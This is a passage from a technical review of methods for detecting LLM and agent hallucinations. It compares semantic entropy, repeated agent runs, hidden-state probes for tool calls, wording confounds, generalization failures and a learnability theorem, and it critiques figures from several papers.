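| The right answer five times and a wrong one five times | 0.69 | Flags it |
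| One valid next action five times and another valid one five times | 0.69 | Flags it, a false positive |

In the first case, all ten answers fall into one group, so the score is −1 × ln 1 = 0. In the other two cases, the answers split evenly between two groups, so the score is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2 = 0.69. If each answer were in its own group, the score would be ln 10 = 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

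In the second case, the score describes the whole set of answers, so the detector flags the agent whether it reported the right answer or the wrong one. Flagging the right answer is a mistake if the detector is judged on factuality. But the model was guessing, so the warning may still help a user decide whether to trust it next time.

The third case arises mainly with agents, because a task often has several good next steps, while a factual question usually has one right answer. An agent looking for the printing firm's invoice could list the files in the March folder or search for the firm's name. If it does each of these half the time, it gets the same score as a model that answers a factual question correctly half the time and gives the same false answer the other half.

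Ten samples also give a noisy estimate. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one otherwise, all ten samples will be that wrong answer in 0.9^10 = 35% of tests, leaving no disagreement to detect. More samples reduce the noise but take more compute, and the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of samples (ten answers make 45 pairs).

Ciosek and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by also using the probability that the model assigned to each answer. If that probability is 0.9, all other meanings together can have at most 0.1, so even one sample is informative. Their method keeps sampling until the entropy estimate is precise enough, and it matched the AUROC of the original method with 59% of the samples. A better entropy estimate still can't help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

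### How often wrong answers stay the same

*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured this for an old model, GPT-3. The researchers asked it roughly 2,000 factual questions, then asked again but began its answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". Depending on the phrase and the set of questions, 83% to 90% of the right answers stayed the same, compared with 33% to 48% of the wrong ones.

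A detector that flagged every changed answer would therefore have caught 52% to 67% of the errors and flagged 10% to 17% of the right answers. That is useful for a method that needs only one extra question, but it would have missed at least a third of the errors. Phrases expressing certainty worked about as well as phrases expressing doubt.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Hazel Kim and colleagues, looks more closely at which errors survive. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and tried to get the right answer out of it without giving it any new information. This re-elicitation test used 30 rewordings of each question, several instructions and five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The results sort the errors into three types:

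| Label | Right answer under any condition? | Any expression of uncertainty? | Counts as a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Yes | Doesn't matter | Yes |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | Yes, at least once | No |
| Confabulation, here called a persistent error | No | Never | Yes |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. They overlook the error because of how the question is worded.

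The labels depend on how many rewordings the researchers try. A persistent error is relabeled as a semantic illusion if another rewording produces the right answer. The reverse can't happen, so the number of persistent errors is an upper limit. Labels based on about ten rewordings mostly agreed with those based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8).

### What the detectors caught

Hazel Kim and colleagues then used the original questions to test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods included SelfCheckGPT but not semantic entropy. The questions covered trivia and other facts and came from two datasets. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had to answer them from memory, and neither model was run as an agent.

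Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty. The table gives their average results, first with labels from three instructions that asked only for an answer, then with a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain:

| Label | "I don't know" invited? | Share of errors | Average hallucination score | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | No | 62% | 0.43 | 35.6% |
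| Persistent error | No | 36% | 0.54 | 34.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | 2% | 0.61 | 22.9% |
| Semantic illusion | Yes | 64% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| Persistent error | Yes | 4% | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | Yes | 32% | 0.57 | 30.8% |

Hazel Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly detect expressed uncertainty, which had the highest score and the lowest miss rate in both halves of the table. If a hallucination is a confident error, flagging an admission of doubt is a false positive, and a detector could score well on a benchmark just by picking out the admissions. They also conclude that the methods are poor at detecting persistent errors, since the detectors missed half of them once the model could say "I don't know".

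Both conclusions need some qualification. The detectors received only the original question, so the fourth instruction could change the labels but not what the detectors flagged. Accordingly, the overall miss rate, weighted by the shares in the table, is 34.8% in both halves. The instruction moved most of the persistent errors into the "expressed uncertainty" group, because a single "I don't know" under any condition is enough for that label.

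Nearly all of those errors had been confident wrong answers to the original question. A user would want a detector to flag them, so calling the flags false positives seems wrong. The top half of the table, where expressed uncertainty makes up only 2% of the errors, is cleaner evidence for the first conclusion.

The blind spot appears only in the bottom half. In the top half, these seven methods missed persistent errors slightly less often than semantic illusions, although across all the methods, detection of persistent errors was 6% lower. The persistent errors that remain in the bottom half are ones the model asserts whatever anyone says to it. They account for about 6% of everything the detectors missed, while semantic illusions account for about two-thirds. These shares could be quite different for other models and questions.

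The miss rate also varied widely among the seven methods, with a standard deviation of 21 to 34 points depending on the label. That is larger than any of the gaps between labels. The gaps could still be consistent from method to method, since the same methods appear in every row, but the averages don't show whether they are.

Detectors based on disagreement catch some persistent errors, probably because a model can be wrong every time without repeating the same wrong answer. If a model wrongly dates a song to 1938, 1941 and 1952 on successive attempts, its semantic entropy is high. A model that answers 1941 every time has a semantic entropy of 0, so the detector misses its error.

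Semantic illusions can also score 0. In the typical case, only 13% of the rewordings led Llama to the right answer, and 17% led Gemma to it. Semantic entropy repeats one wording, so if that wording misleads the model, all ten samples may contain the same error. The experiment didn't include semantic entropy, so this is a deduction from how the method works. It suggests that a detector should reword the question as well as repeat it.

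### Two meanings of "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" has two meanings in these papers. In the work on semantic entropy, it means an arbitrary error that changes from one sample to the next, which is the kind semantic entropy is meant to catch. Ciosek and colleagues describe it as the model "randomly adding spurious facts". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, it means an error that no rewording corrects. Yarin Gal co-authored both that paper and the 2023 paper on semantic entropy. A claim that a detector "catches confabulations" could therefore be true in one sense and false in the other.

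Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means either. The audit by Hazel Kim and colleagues covered papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% of them defined a hallucination as a confident error. Only 23% used a definition based on wrong facts and also treated hallucination as distinct from uncertainty. Another 11%, including SelfCheckGPT, used uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination. The team also surveyed 24 first authors of papers on the subject. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

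### Repeating an agent's work

A detector can resample an agent's final message, as it would a chatbot's, but it can also resample the next action or the whole run. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), most earlier work estimates uncertainty only for the final answer, while an agent's user needs an estimate for the whole run.

Comparing actions is also harder than comparing answers. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two different database queries can return the same result, and that two identical calls can return different results if the environment changes between them. Whether two clicks on a website are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do. The language models that group answers by meaning can't determine this from the text, so each kind of task needs its own test of equivalence.

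Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether agreement between repeated runs of a task predicts that the first run succeeded. They had five models carry out 478 tasks, most of them simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench. Each model did every task once with as little randomness as possible and three more times with some randomness. The tasks have no hallucination labels, so the study tested how well this method detects failure in general.

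| What the detector uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement on the types of action taken | 0.71 |
| The agent's own assessment of its run | 0.69 |
| Agreement on the outcome, according to an LLM judge | 0.69 |
| The probabilities the model gave to the words of its actions | 0.63 |
| Agreement between closing messages | 0.60 |

These averages use the best variant of each method for each model and set of tasks, which makes methods with many variants look better than they are. The word-probability method had the most variants and was also the least stable. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, one word-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 when taken from only the first turn. Scores taken from closing messages did worst, perhaps because an agent that has failed often ends with the same kind of message as one that has succeeded.

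Successful runs tend to be shorter, so counting the agent's turns works almost as well as methods that take more computation. On the customer-service tasks, turn count gives an average AUROC of 0.66. Agreement on the outcome reaches 0.68 but requires three extra runs and a judge.

Bouchard and Chauhan also compared individual pairs of runs, which shows where the mistakes come from:

| Pair of runs | Judge found the same outcome | Similarity of the sequences of actions |
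|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 95% | 0.74 |
| One succeeded | 22% | 0.58 |
| Both failed | 40% | 0.52 |

The top row is the best evidence here that valid alternatives matter. Pairs of successful runs nearly always reached the same outcome, but their action sequences were only 0.74 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector that compared actions would treat the differences as disagreement. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, who also behaved slightly differently each time. Bouchard and Chauhan didn't count how many false positives valid alternatives caused.

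Comparing outcomes removes most of this problem, but a detector can still flag a successful run because its rerun failed. Suppose a detector reruns each task once and flags the original run if the outcome differs. If the failed run came first in half of the mixed pairs, then based on these figures the detector would catch about 64% of failures and flag about 27% of successes. Nearly nine in ten of those false positives would occur because the rerun failed, and the rest because the judge considered two successful runs different.

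The bottom row shows the false negatives. Failed runs ended the same way 40% of the time, so an agent can fail consistently. Only 11% of gpt-4o-mini's runs on the telecom tasks succeeded, and agreement on the outcome was, if anything, a sign of failure (AUROC 0.34).

### When the samples share an early error

In the *AgentHallu* example, an agent guessed in step 1 that a paper's publisher was Elsevier and repeated the guess in step 4. Suppose the model would guess Elsevier half of the time and the right publisher, say Springer, the other half. Ten samples of step 1 would then split about evenly and score around 0.69. But by step 4, "Elsevier" is part of the model's input, so ten samples of that step might all give Elsevier and score 0, even though the agent has found no new evidence about the publisher.

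Information theory has an exact way to express this. Write A for the early decision and B for the later one. Then

H(B) = H(B | A) + I(A; B)

H(B) is the entropy of the later decision over complete reruns, H(B | A) is the average entropy left once the early decision is fixed, and I(A; B) is the part of H(B) that comes from uncertainty about the early decision. In the example, H(B | A) is 0 and I(A; B) is 0.69, which add up to the H(B) of 0.69. A detector that resamples only the current step measures H(B | A) and misses I(A; B). *UProp* (2025) estimates both, and its experiments indicate that I(A; B) matters for judging an agent's decisions.

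An experiment by Bouchard and Chauhan fits this explanation. They used 50 recorded airline conversations by gpt-4o-mini, 38 of which had failed. At each of 647 points, they resampled the agent's next action five times without changing the history. On average, the new action had the same name as the original 92% of the time. The best score based on this agreement had an AUROC of only 0.59.

That doesn't prove that early errors caused the agreement. Many of the steps may have had one obvious next action regardless of any earlier error. Bouchard and Chauhan also say that the sample is too small to establish much. A direct test would insert an early error into some runs but not into otherwise identical ones, then compare how much the later samples agree.

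Shared errors also make it risky to combine the scores of separate steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues give an example of a run with two steps, each of which succeeds half of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the run a 25% chance of success. But if both steps depend on the same guess, they succeed or fail together, and the true chance is 50%. If each step succeeds only when the other fails, the true chance is 0%. In both cases the combined estimate is wrong even though each step's estimate is accurate.

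In experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, errors at different steps were linked. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

Rerunning the whole task can expose an error like the Elsevier one, because the agent may make a different early guess, but it can't expose an error that comes from outside the model. If a file reader always returns €1,340 for an invoice of €1,840, the agent will report €1,340 in every run, and the semantic entropy will be 0.

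## Probes: detectors that read the model's internal activity

Repeated sampling can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because it relies on the answers disagreeing. A probe needs only one answer because it reads the model's internal activity, on the theory that this activity differs when the model gets something wrong.

An LLM splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which encodes the token and information from the text before it. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to choose the next token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

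To train a probe, researchers run the model on cases with known labels, record the hidden states and fit a small classifier to them. The simplest classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(hallucinated) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3. The total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the probability would be 69%. Training sets the weights and constant without changing the LLM. It favors any pattern that separates the two groups of cases, which could be the topic or wording as easily as the error.

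### A probe for tool calls

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested probes on agents that use calculators for finance, health, shopping and similar tasks. The probes read the last layer's hidden states at three places in a tool call: the first token of the tool's name, the arguments (averaged over all their tokens) and the closing bracket. They can therefore score a call after the model writes it but before the harness runs it.

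The labels come from a public dataset that pairs each request with a reference call. Healy and colleagues removed the reference call, had the model write its own, and compared the two. If the tool's name or the arguments still differed after software had standardized their format, they labeled the model's call as hallucinated.

Labeling tool calls by comparing their text with a reference call can mislabel valid calls. Suppose a user asks for the monthly payment on a five-year loan, and the tool accepts the term in years or months. If the reference call says 60 months and the agent writes 5 years, the payment is the same but the arguments don't match. A probe trained on such labels learns partly to predict where an agent will depart from the dataset's conventions. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to recognize equivalent calls by comparing text.

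They compared the probe with two methods that ask the agent three times and measure whether the calls agree. One of these, non-contradiction probability, compares tool names and arguments, and the other measures how similar the calls are. These are the published results:

| Model | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Probe | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
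| | Non-contradiction | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| | Similarity | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| | Non-contradiction | 1.00 | 0.733 | 0.846 | 0.935 |
| | Similarity | 1.00 | 0.731 | 0.845 | 0.935 |
| Qwen-7B | Probe | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| | Non-contradiction | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| | Similarity | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Healy and colleagues conclude that the probe has higher recall than sampling for all three models. But although the table's caption says that the figures are for hallucinated calls, the probe's rows are averages over hallucinated and sound calls. A more detailed table in the same paper separates them:

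| Model | Precision | Recall | Sound calls flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.53 | 3% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 18% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 24% | 74% | 83% |

Qwen-7B was the only model for which the probe caught more hallucinated calls than sampling did, but for that model the probe was less accurate than a detector that never flags anything.

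### Did both methods face the same calls?

The sampling rows show how common hallucinated calls were in that test. If a detector has perfect precision, its only mistakes are missed hallucinations, so with base rate π and recall r,

1 − accuracy = π(1 − r)

The hallucination rate π is 24% (0.05 / 0.21) for GPT-OSS-20B, 24% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 11% for Qwen-7B. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore be 76% accurate for the first two models and about 89% accurate for Qwen-7B. The probe's published accuracy is higher than this only for GPT-OSS-20B.

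However, the probe's own results list 24%, 43% and 17% of calls as hallucinated. Rounding can't explain the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B, so for those models the probe and the sampling methods can't have been tested on the same set of labelled calls. The paper does not specify which calls were used to test the sampling methods.

It is also unclear which calls the probe was tested on. Healy and colleagues collected 2,411 calls per model and write that they set aside 20% (about 482) for testing. But their results cover all 2,411 calls for two of the models and 2,000 for Qwen-7B. If those results include calls the probe was trained on, its scores are too high.

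The near-perfect precision of sampling should also be treated with caution, because the paper doesn't specify which of the three attempts the label describes. At most one version of a call can match the reference, so when the attempts disagree, at least one is wrong by this standard. If a case counted as hallucinated when any attempt failed to match, nearly every flag would be correct automatically.

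Shan and colleagues found that 7.9% of a coding agent's calls were hallucinated. At that base rate, about 60% of the probe's flags would be correct for GPT-OSS-20B, 23% for Llama-3.1-8B and 18% for Qwen-7B.

### More models and longer runs

Later work suggests that probes work better at some earlier layers than at the last one. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained logistic regression probes on 18 models, reading the last token of each call at every fifth layer. Their main analysis excluded models that got at least a fifth of the calls wrong. For most of the remaining models, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, with the best results in the middle and later layers. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with 8 billion.

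The probes also detected kinds of error they weren't trained on. A probe trained on wrong values, missing arguments and broken syntax often reached an AUROC above 0.75 on invented tools, unnecessary calls and arguments of the wrong type. This suggests it had learned something fairly general about incorrect calls.

A probe with an AUROC above 0.80 can still produce many false positives. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of the correct calls by the largest models and 50% to 60% of those by the 8-billion-parameter models. If 7.9% of calls were wrong, the base rate for the coding agent, fewer than one in five flagged calls would actually be wrong, even for the largest models. These estimates are rough because each model was tested on only about 225 calls, most of them correct.

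*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tested a probe on agents that work through several steps of office, banking and travel tasks, rather than on single calls like those above. On ordinary runs, the probe's AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.70 for the three models tested. The average entropy of the tokens in the call, a simpler score that requires no training, reached 0.72 to 0.80. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens.

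The comparison gives entropy a slight advantage, because Bhandari and Lingthep's probe reads the hidden state just before the model starts writing the call, while the entropy score covers the call itself. The probes also learned from only about 340 labelled steps per model. None of the differences on ordinary runs was statistically significant. Yeats and colleagues found the opposite for single calls, where a similar score based on token probabilities averaged 0.62 for the smaller models and did worse than the probes.

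### Error or wording?

A probe can score well on a test set without detecting errors. Suppose the right answers are short phrases and the wrong ones are full sentences. The model's hidden states encode the length and style of the text it has read, so a probe can use those features to separate the two groups.

To measure how often this happens, *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of answers. All 22 ran on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few also ran on 11 other models. In four of the collections, the correct and hallucinated answers are part of the text given to the model.

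Hussain and Kantarcioglu added a control that does not use the model's internal activity. It represents each answer by the words it contains, giving rare words more weight, and calculates how similar the hallucinated answer is to the reference answer. If the control predicts the labels, wording alone is enough to predict them, so a similar score from a probe is not evidence that the probe detects anything else. They treat a result as suspect if it is within 0.05 of the control's.

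The table gives the AUROC of the control, two probes and SelfCheckGPT, which uses repeated sampling. SAPLMA, a 2023 probe, reads the last token at one layer. DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu built themselves, uses the differences between hidden states at four layers.

| Collection | Text-only control | SAPLMA | DRIFT | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
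| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Legal | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (common myths) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| RAGTruth (answers from documents) | none | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench (several subjects) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96, but a control that has the reference answer does slightly better, which casts doubt on DRIFT's result. The control may exaggerate the problem, since it could score well simply because a wrong answer differs from the right one. The stronger evidence is that DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

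Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only SAPLMA and DRIFT perform consistently well. Both have an average AUROC of 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. A variant of DRIFT that leaves out the differences between layers does equally well, so the useful information seems to be in the upper layers themselves.

Even these two lead the control only narrowly on TruthfulQA, SAPLMA by 0.06 and DRIFT by 0.04, which is within the margin that the paper treats as suspect. The paper's strictest check requires a clear lead over the control and a confidence interval entirely above 0.80. Three results passed it, all on HaluBench: one from DRIFT, one from a probe that compares hidden states before and after the answer, and one from a combination of four methods. The paper does not list SAPLMA's HaluBench result among those checked.

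HaluBench also has wording effects. The paper's text gives a figure of about 0.50 for the control there, but its results table lists 0.77. HaluBench's builders created some of the hallucinations by altering correct answers, which may have left traces in the wording.

The paper is also inconsistent about RAGTruth. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table lists one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The method at 0.78 measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. If that figure is right, Hussain and Kantarcioglu are wrong to describe RAGTruth as unsolved.

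### When the data change

Earlier results on RAGTruth had looked much better. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) traced this to uneven hallucination rates across the dataset's three tasks, which are answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers on the structured data task, compared with 52% and 46% on the other two.

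A rule that flags every answer on the structured data task has an AUROC of 0.71. Published AUROCs for four detectors that use the model's internals ranged from 0.70 to 0.75. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a probe that recognized the structured data task perfectly from hidden states. A detector can therefore appear to detect errors when it is only recognizing the task. Within individual tasks, SAPLMA's AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60.

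They then trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages:

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP, which compares the model's use of its documents and its memory | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on features extracted from hidden states | 0.71 | 0.48 |
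| Random forest, a vote among many decision trees | 0.70 | 0.50 |

On SQuAD, all of them performed close to chance. Logistic regression also failed when trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu found similar results. They trained DRIFT on each of their six collections and tested it on the other five, and in 26 of the 30 pairings its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.60. The best pairing reached 0.73. The worst, trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench, reached only 0.31, which means that in this pairing DRIFT usually ranked sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones.

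Probes for tool calls seem to transfer somewhat better. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, probes for wrong argument values had an AUROC of at least 0.92 when the training and test calls came from the same large dataset. When the calls came from different datasets, the AUROC peaked at 0.70 to 0.75. But *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) calls a change in the data the main obstacle to using its detector, which reads hidden states at each step of a model's reasoning.

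### Scores that need no training

Some detectors need no training and instead measure the geometry of the hidden states, such as how spread out they are across the tokens of an answer. These detectors can't learn the quirks of a training set, but they can still fail when the subject changes.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three geometric measures on multiplication, the dates of historical events, and counting words. They made answers wrong by adding a number to the correct one. For the largest errors, the best measure in each subject had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.75 on history and 0.65 on counting. When they mixed the subjects, the three measures had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.60.

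For example, suppose sound answers score 10 in mathematics and 20 in history, and wrong answers score 12 and 22. Within each subject, wrong answers score higher than sound ones, so the AUROC is 1. When the subjects are mixed, wrong answers in mathematics score lower than sound answers in history, so the AUROC falls to 0.75.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with altered versions of itself. For an answer of 2,438, they also scored 2,437, 2,439 and four other nearby numbers. If f is the score of the original, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the altered versions' scores, the corrected score is

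f* = (f − μ) / s

This raised the AUROC on mixed subjects to between 0.89 and 0.96, even for the smallest errors. To use the method, someone has to locate the answer and produce plausible alternatives, which is easy for a number but much harder for a plan or a database query.

The measures also respond to different faults. Two detected irrelevant answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96, but scored 0.03 and 0.08 on answers that repeated themselves with contradictory numbers. The third detected those contradictory answers perfectly but did worse than chance on answers that broke off early. A user who relied on only one measure would miss some kinds of error almost completely.

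### Why use a probe at all?

The clearest advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, SAPLMA took about 0.1 seconds per case once the hidden states were available, while SelfCheckGPT had to generate ten more answers. Like StateMirror, a probe can also stop a bad tool call before it runs, and it might catch errors that StateMirror can't, such as an agent opening the April invoice instead of the March one. However, it would give only a score and no explanation.

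Probes may also catch errors that output probabilities miss. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the probability a model gave to its own words hardly distinguished hallucinated answers from other answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth. SAPLMA, a probe, reached 0.75 on TruthfulQA, so the model's hidden states contained information about hallucination that the probabilities did not. On RAGTruth, however, SAPLMA did no better than chance.

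*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* found that internal signals were the most informative for persistent errors, which repeated sampling can miss. But *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods that read fixed hidden states also fail when a model is consistently and confidently wrong.

Outsiders still usually can't probe commercial models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gets around this by having a second, open model read the answer and applying the probe to that model's hidden states. The probe's calculation takes less than half a millisecond, though the second model has to process the text first. However, the second model receives only the text, so its hidden states can't show whether the first model was guessing.

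### What a detector can learn from true statements alone

Probes such as SAPLMA learn from labelled errors, which are hard to collect. True statements are much easier to find, but Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector usually cannot learn to detect hallucinations from true statements alone, under the following assumptions.

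There is a countable set X of possible statements and a countable collection of "languages" L₁, L₂, and so on. Each language is a subset of X containing the statements that would be true if the world were a certain way. An adversary picks both the real language K from the collection and the set G of statements that the LLM produces. The LLM hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

At each step, the adversary shows the detector one true statement. Statements can repeat, but every statement in K must eventually appear. The detector can check whether a statement belongs to G or to any candidate language, but it doesn't have access to which candidate is K. It then guesses whether the LLM hallucinates. It succeeds "in the limit" if, after some finite number of steps, all its guesses are right. It must do this for every K in the collection, every G and every order of presentation.

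According to the theorem, such a detector exists if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit, meaning that some algorithm, given the same true statements, eventually identifies which language is K and never changes its answer after that. Dana Angluin characterized the identifiable collections in 1980, and few collections qualify.

One half of the proof is simple, because an algorithm that identifies K can serve as a detector by checking more and more of the LLM's statements against K. For the other half, Karbasi and colleagues turn a detector into an identification algorithm by treating each candidate language as if it were the LLM's output. They discard a candidate if it lacks a true statement already seen, or if the detector flags it for containing a false one. The first remaining candidate in the list is eventually K.

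The detector is needed because no true statement conflicts with a language that contains all of K and more. For example, suppose a counter may stop at some number or run forever, and statement n is "the counter will reach n". An LLM that asserts all of these statements hallucinates if the counter ever stops.

The adversary first shows statement 1 repeatedly. This would be the full list of truths if the counter stopped at 1, so the detector must eventually flag the LLM as hallucinating. The adversary then shows statement 2 until the detector flags the LLM again, then statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so this is a valid presentation of a counter that runs forever, and the LLM was not hallucinating. But the detector has flagged it infinitely many times, so it never settled on the right answer.

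Karbasi and colleagues wrongly say that no detector exists for their example collection of languages, which consists of the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. The smallest number in each language identifies it and must eventually appear, so a detector that always guesses the smallest number seen so far will end up with the right language. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

Labelled errors make a successful detector possible for every countable collection. The adversary must now present every statement in X, each correctly labelled true or false, and the detector flags the LLM as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the LLM produces. If the counter in the example stops at 5, the adversary eventually presents the statement "the counter will reach 6" with the label "false", and the detector finds that the LLM asserts it.

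This is a much weaker guarantee than a user would want. The detector only has to decide whether the LLM ever hallucinates, not which of its answers are wrong. It can take unlimited time, and it works by waiting for a labelled copy of the false statement, so it never has to judge anything new. A real probe learns from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled cases and has to judge statements outside that set. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

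The impossibility result is also limited, because it assumes that the detector learns about the world only from the true statements it is shown. StateMirror can look in the folder, which amounts to getting a label on demand. The theorem also doesn't model hidden states, so it doesn't rule out a probe that works without labelled errors. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, though, established methods that don't need labels, such as MIND, HaloScope and HalluShift, scored between 0.31 and 0.67 on HaluBench, while SAPLMA and DRIFT, which train on labelled errors, scored 0.91.
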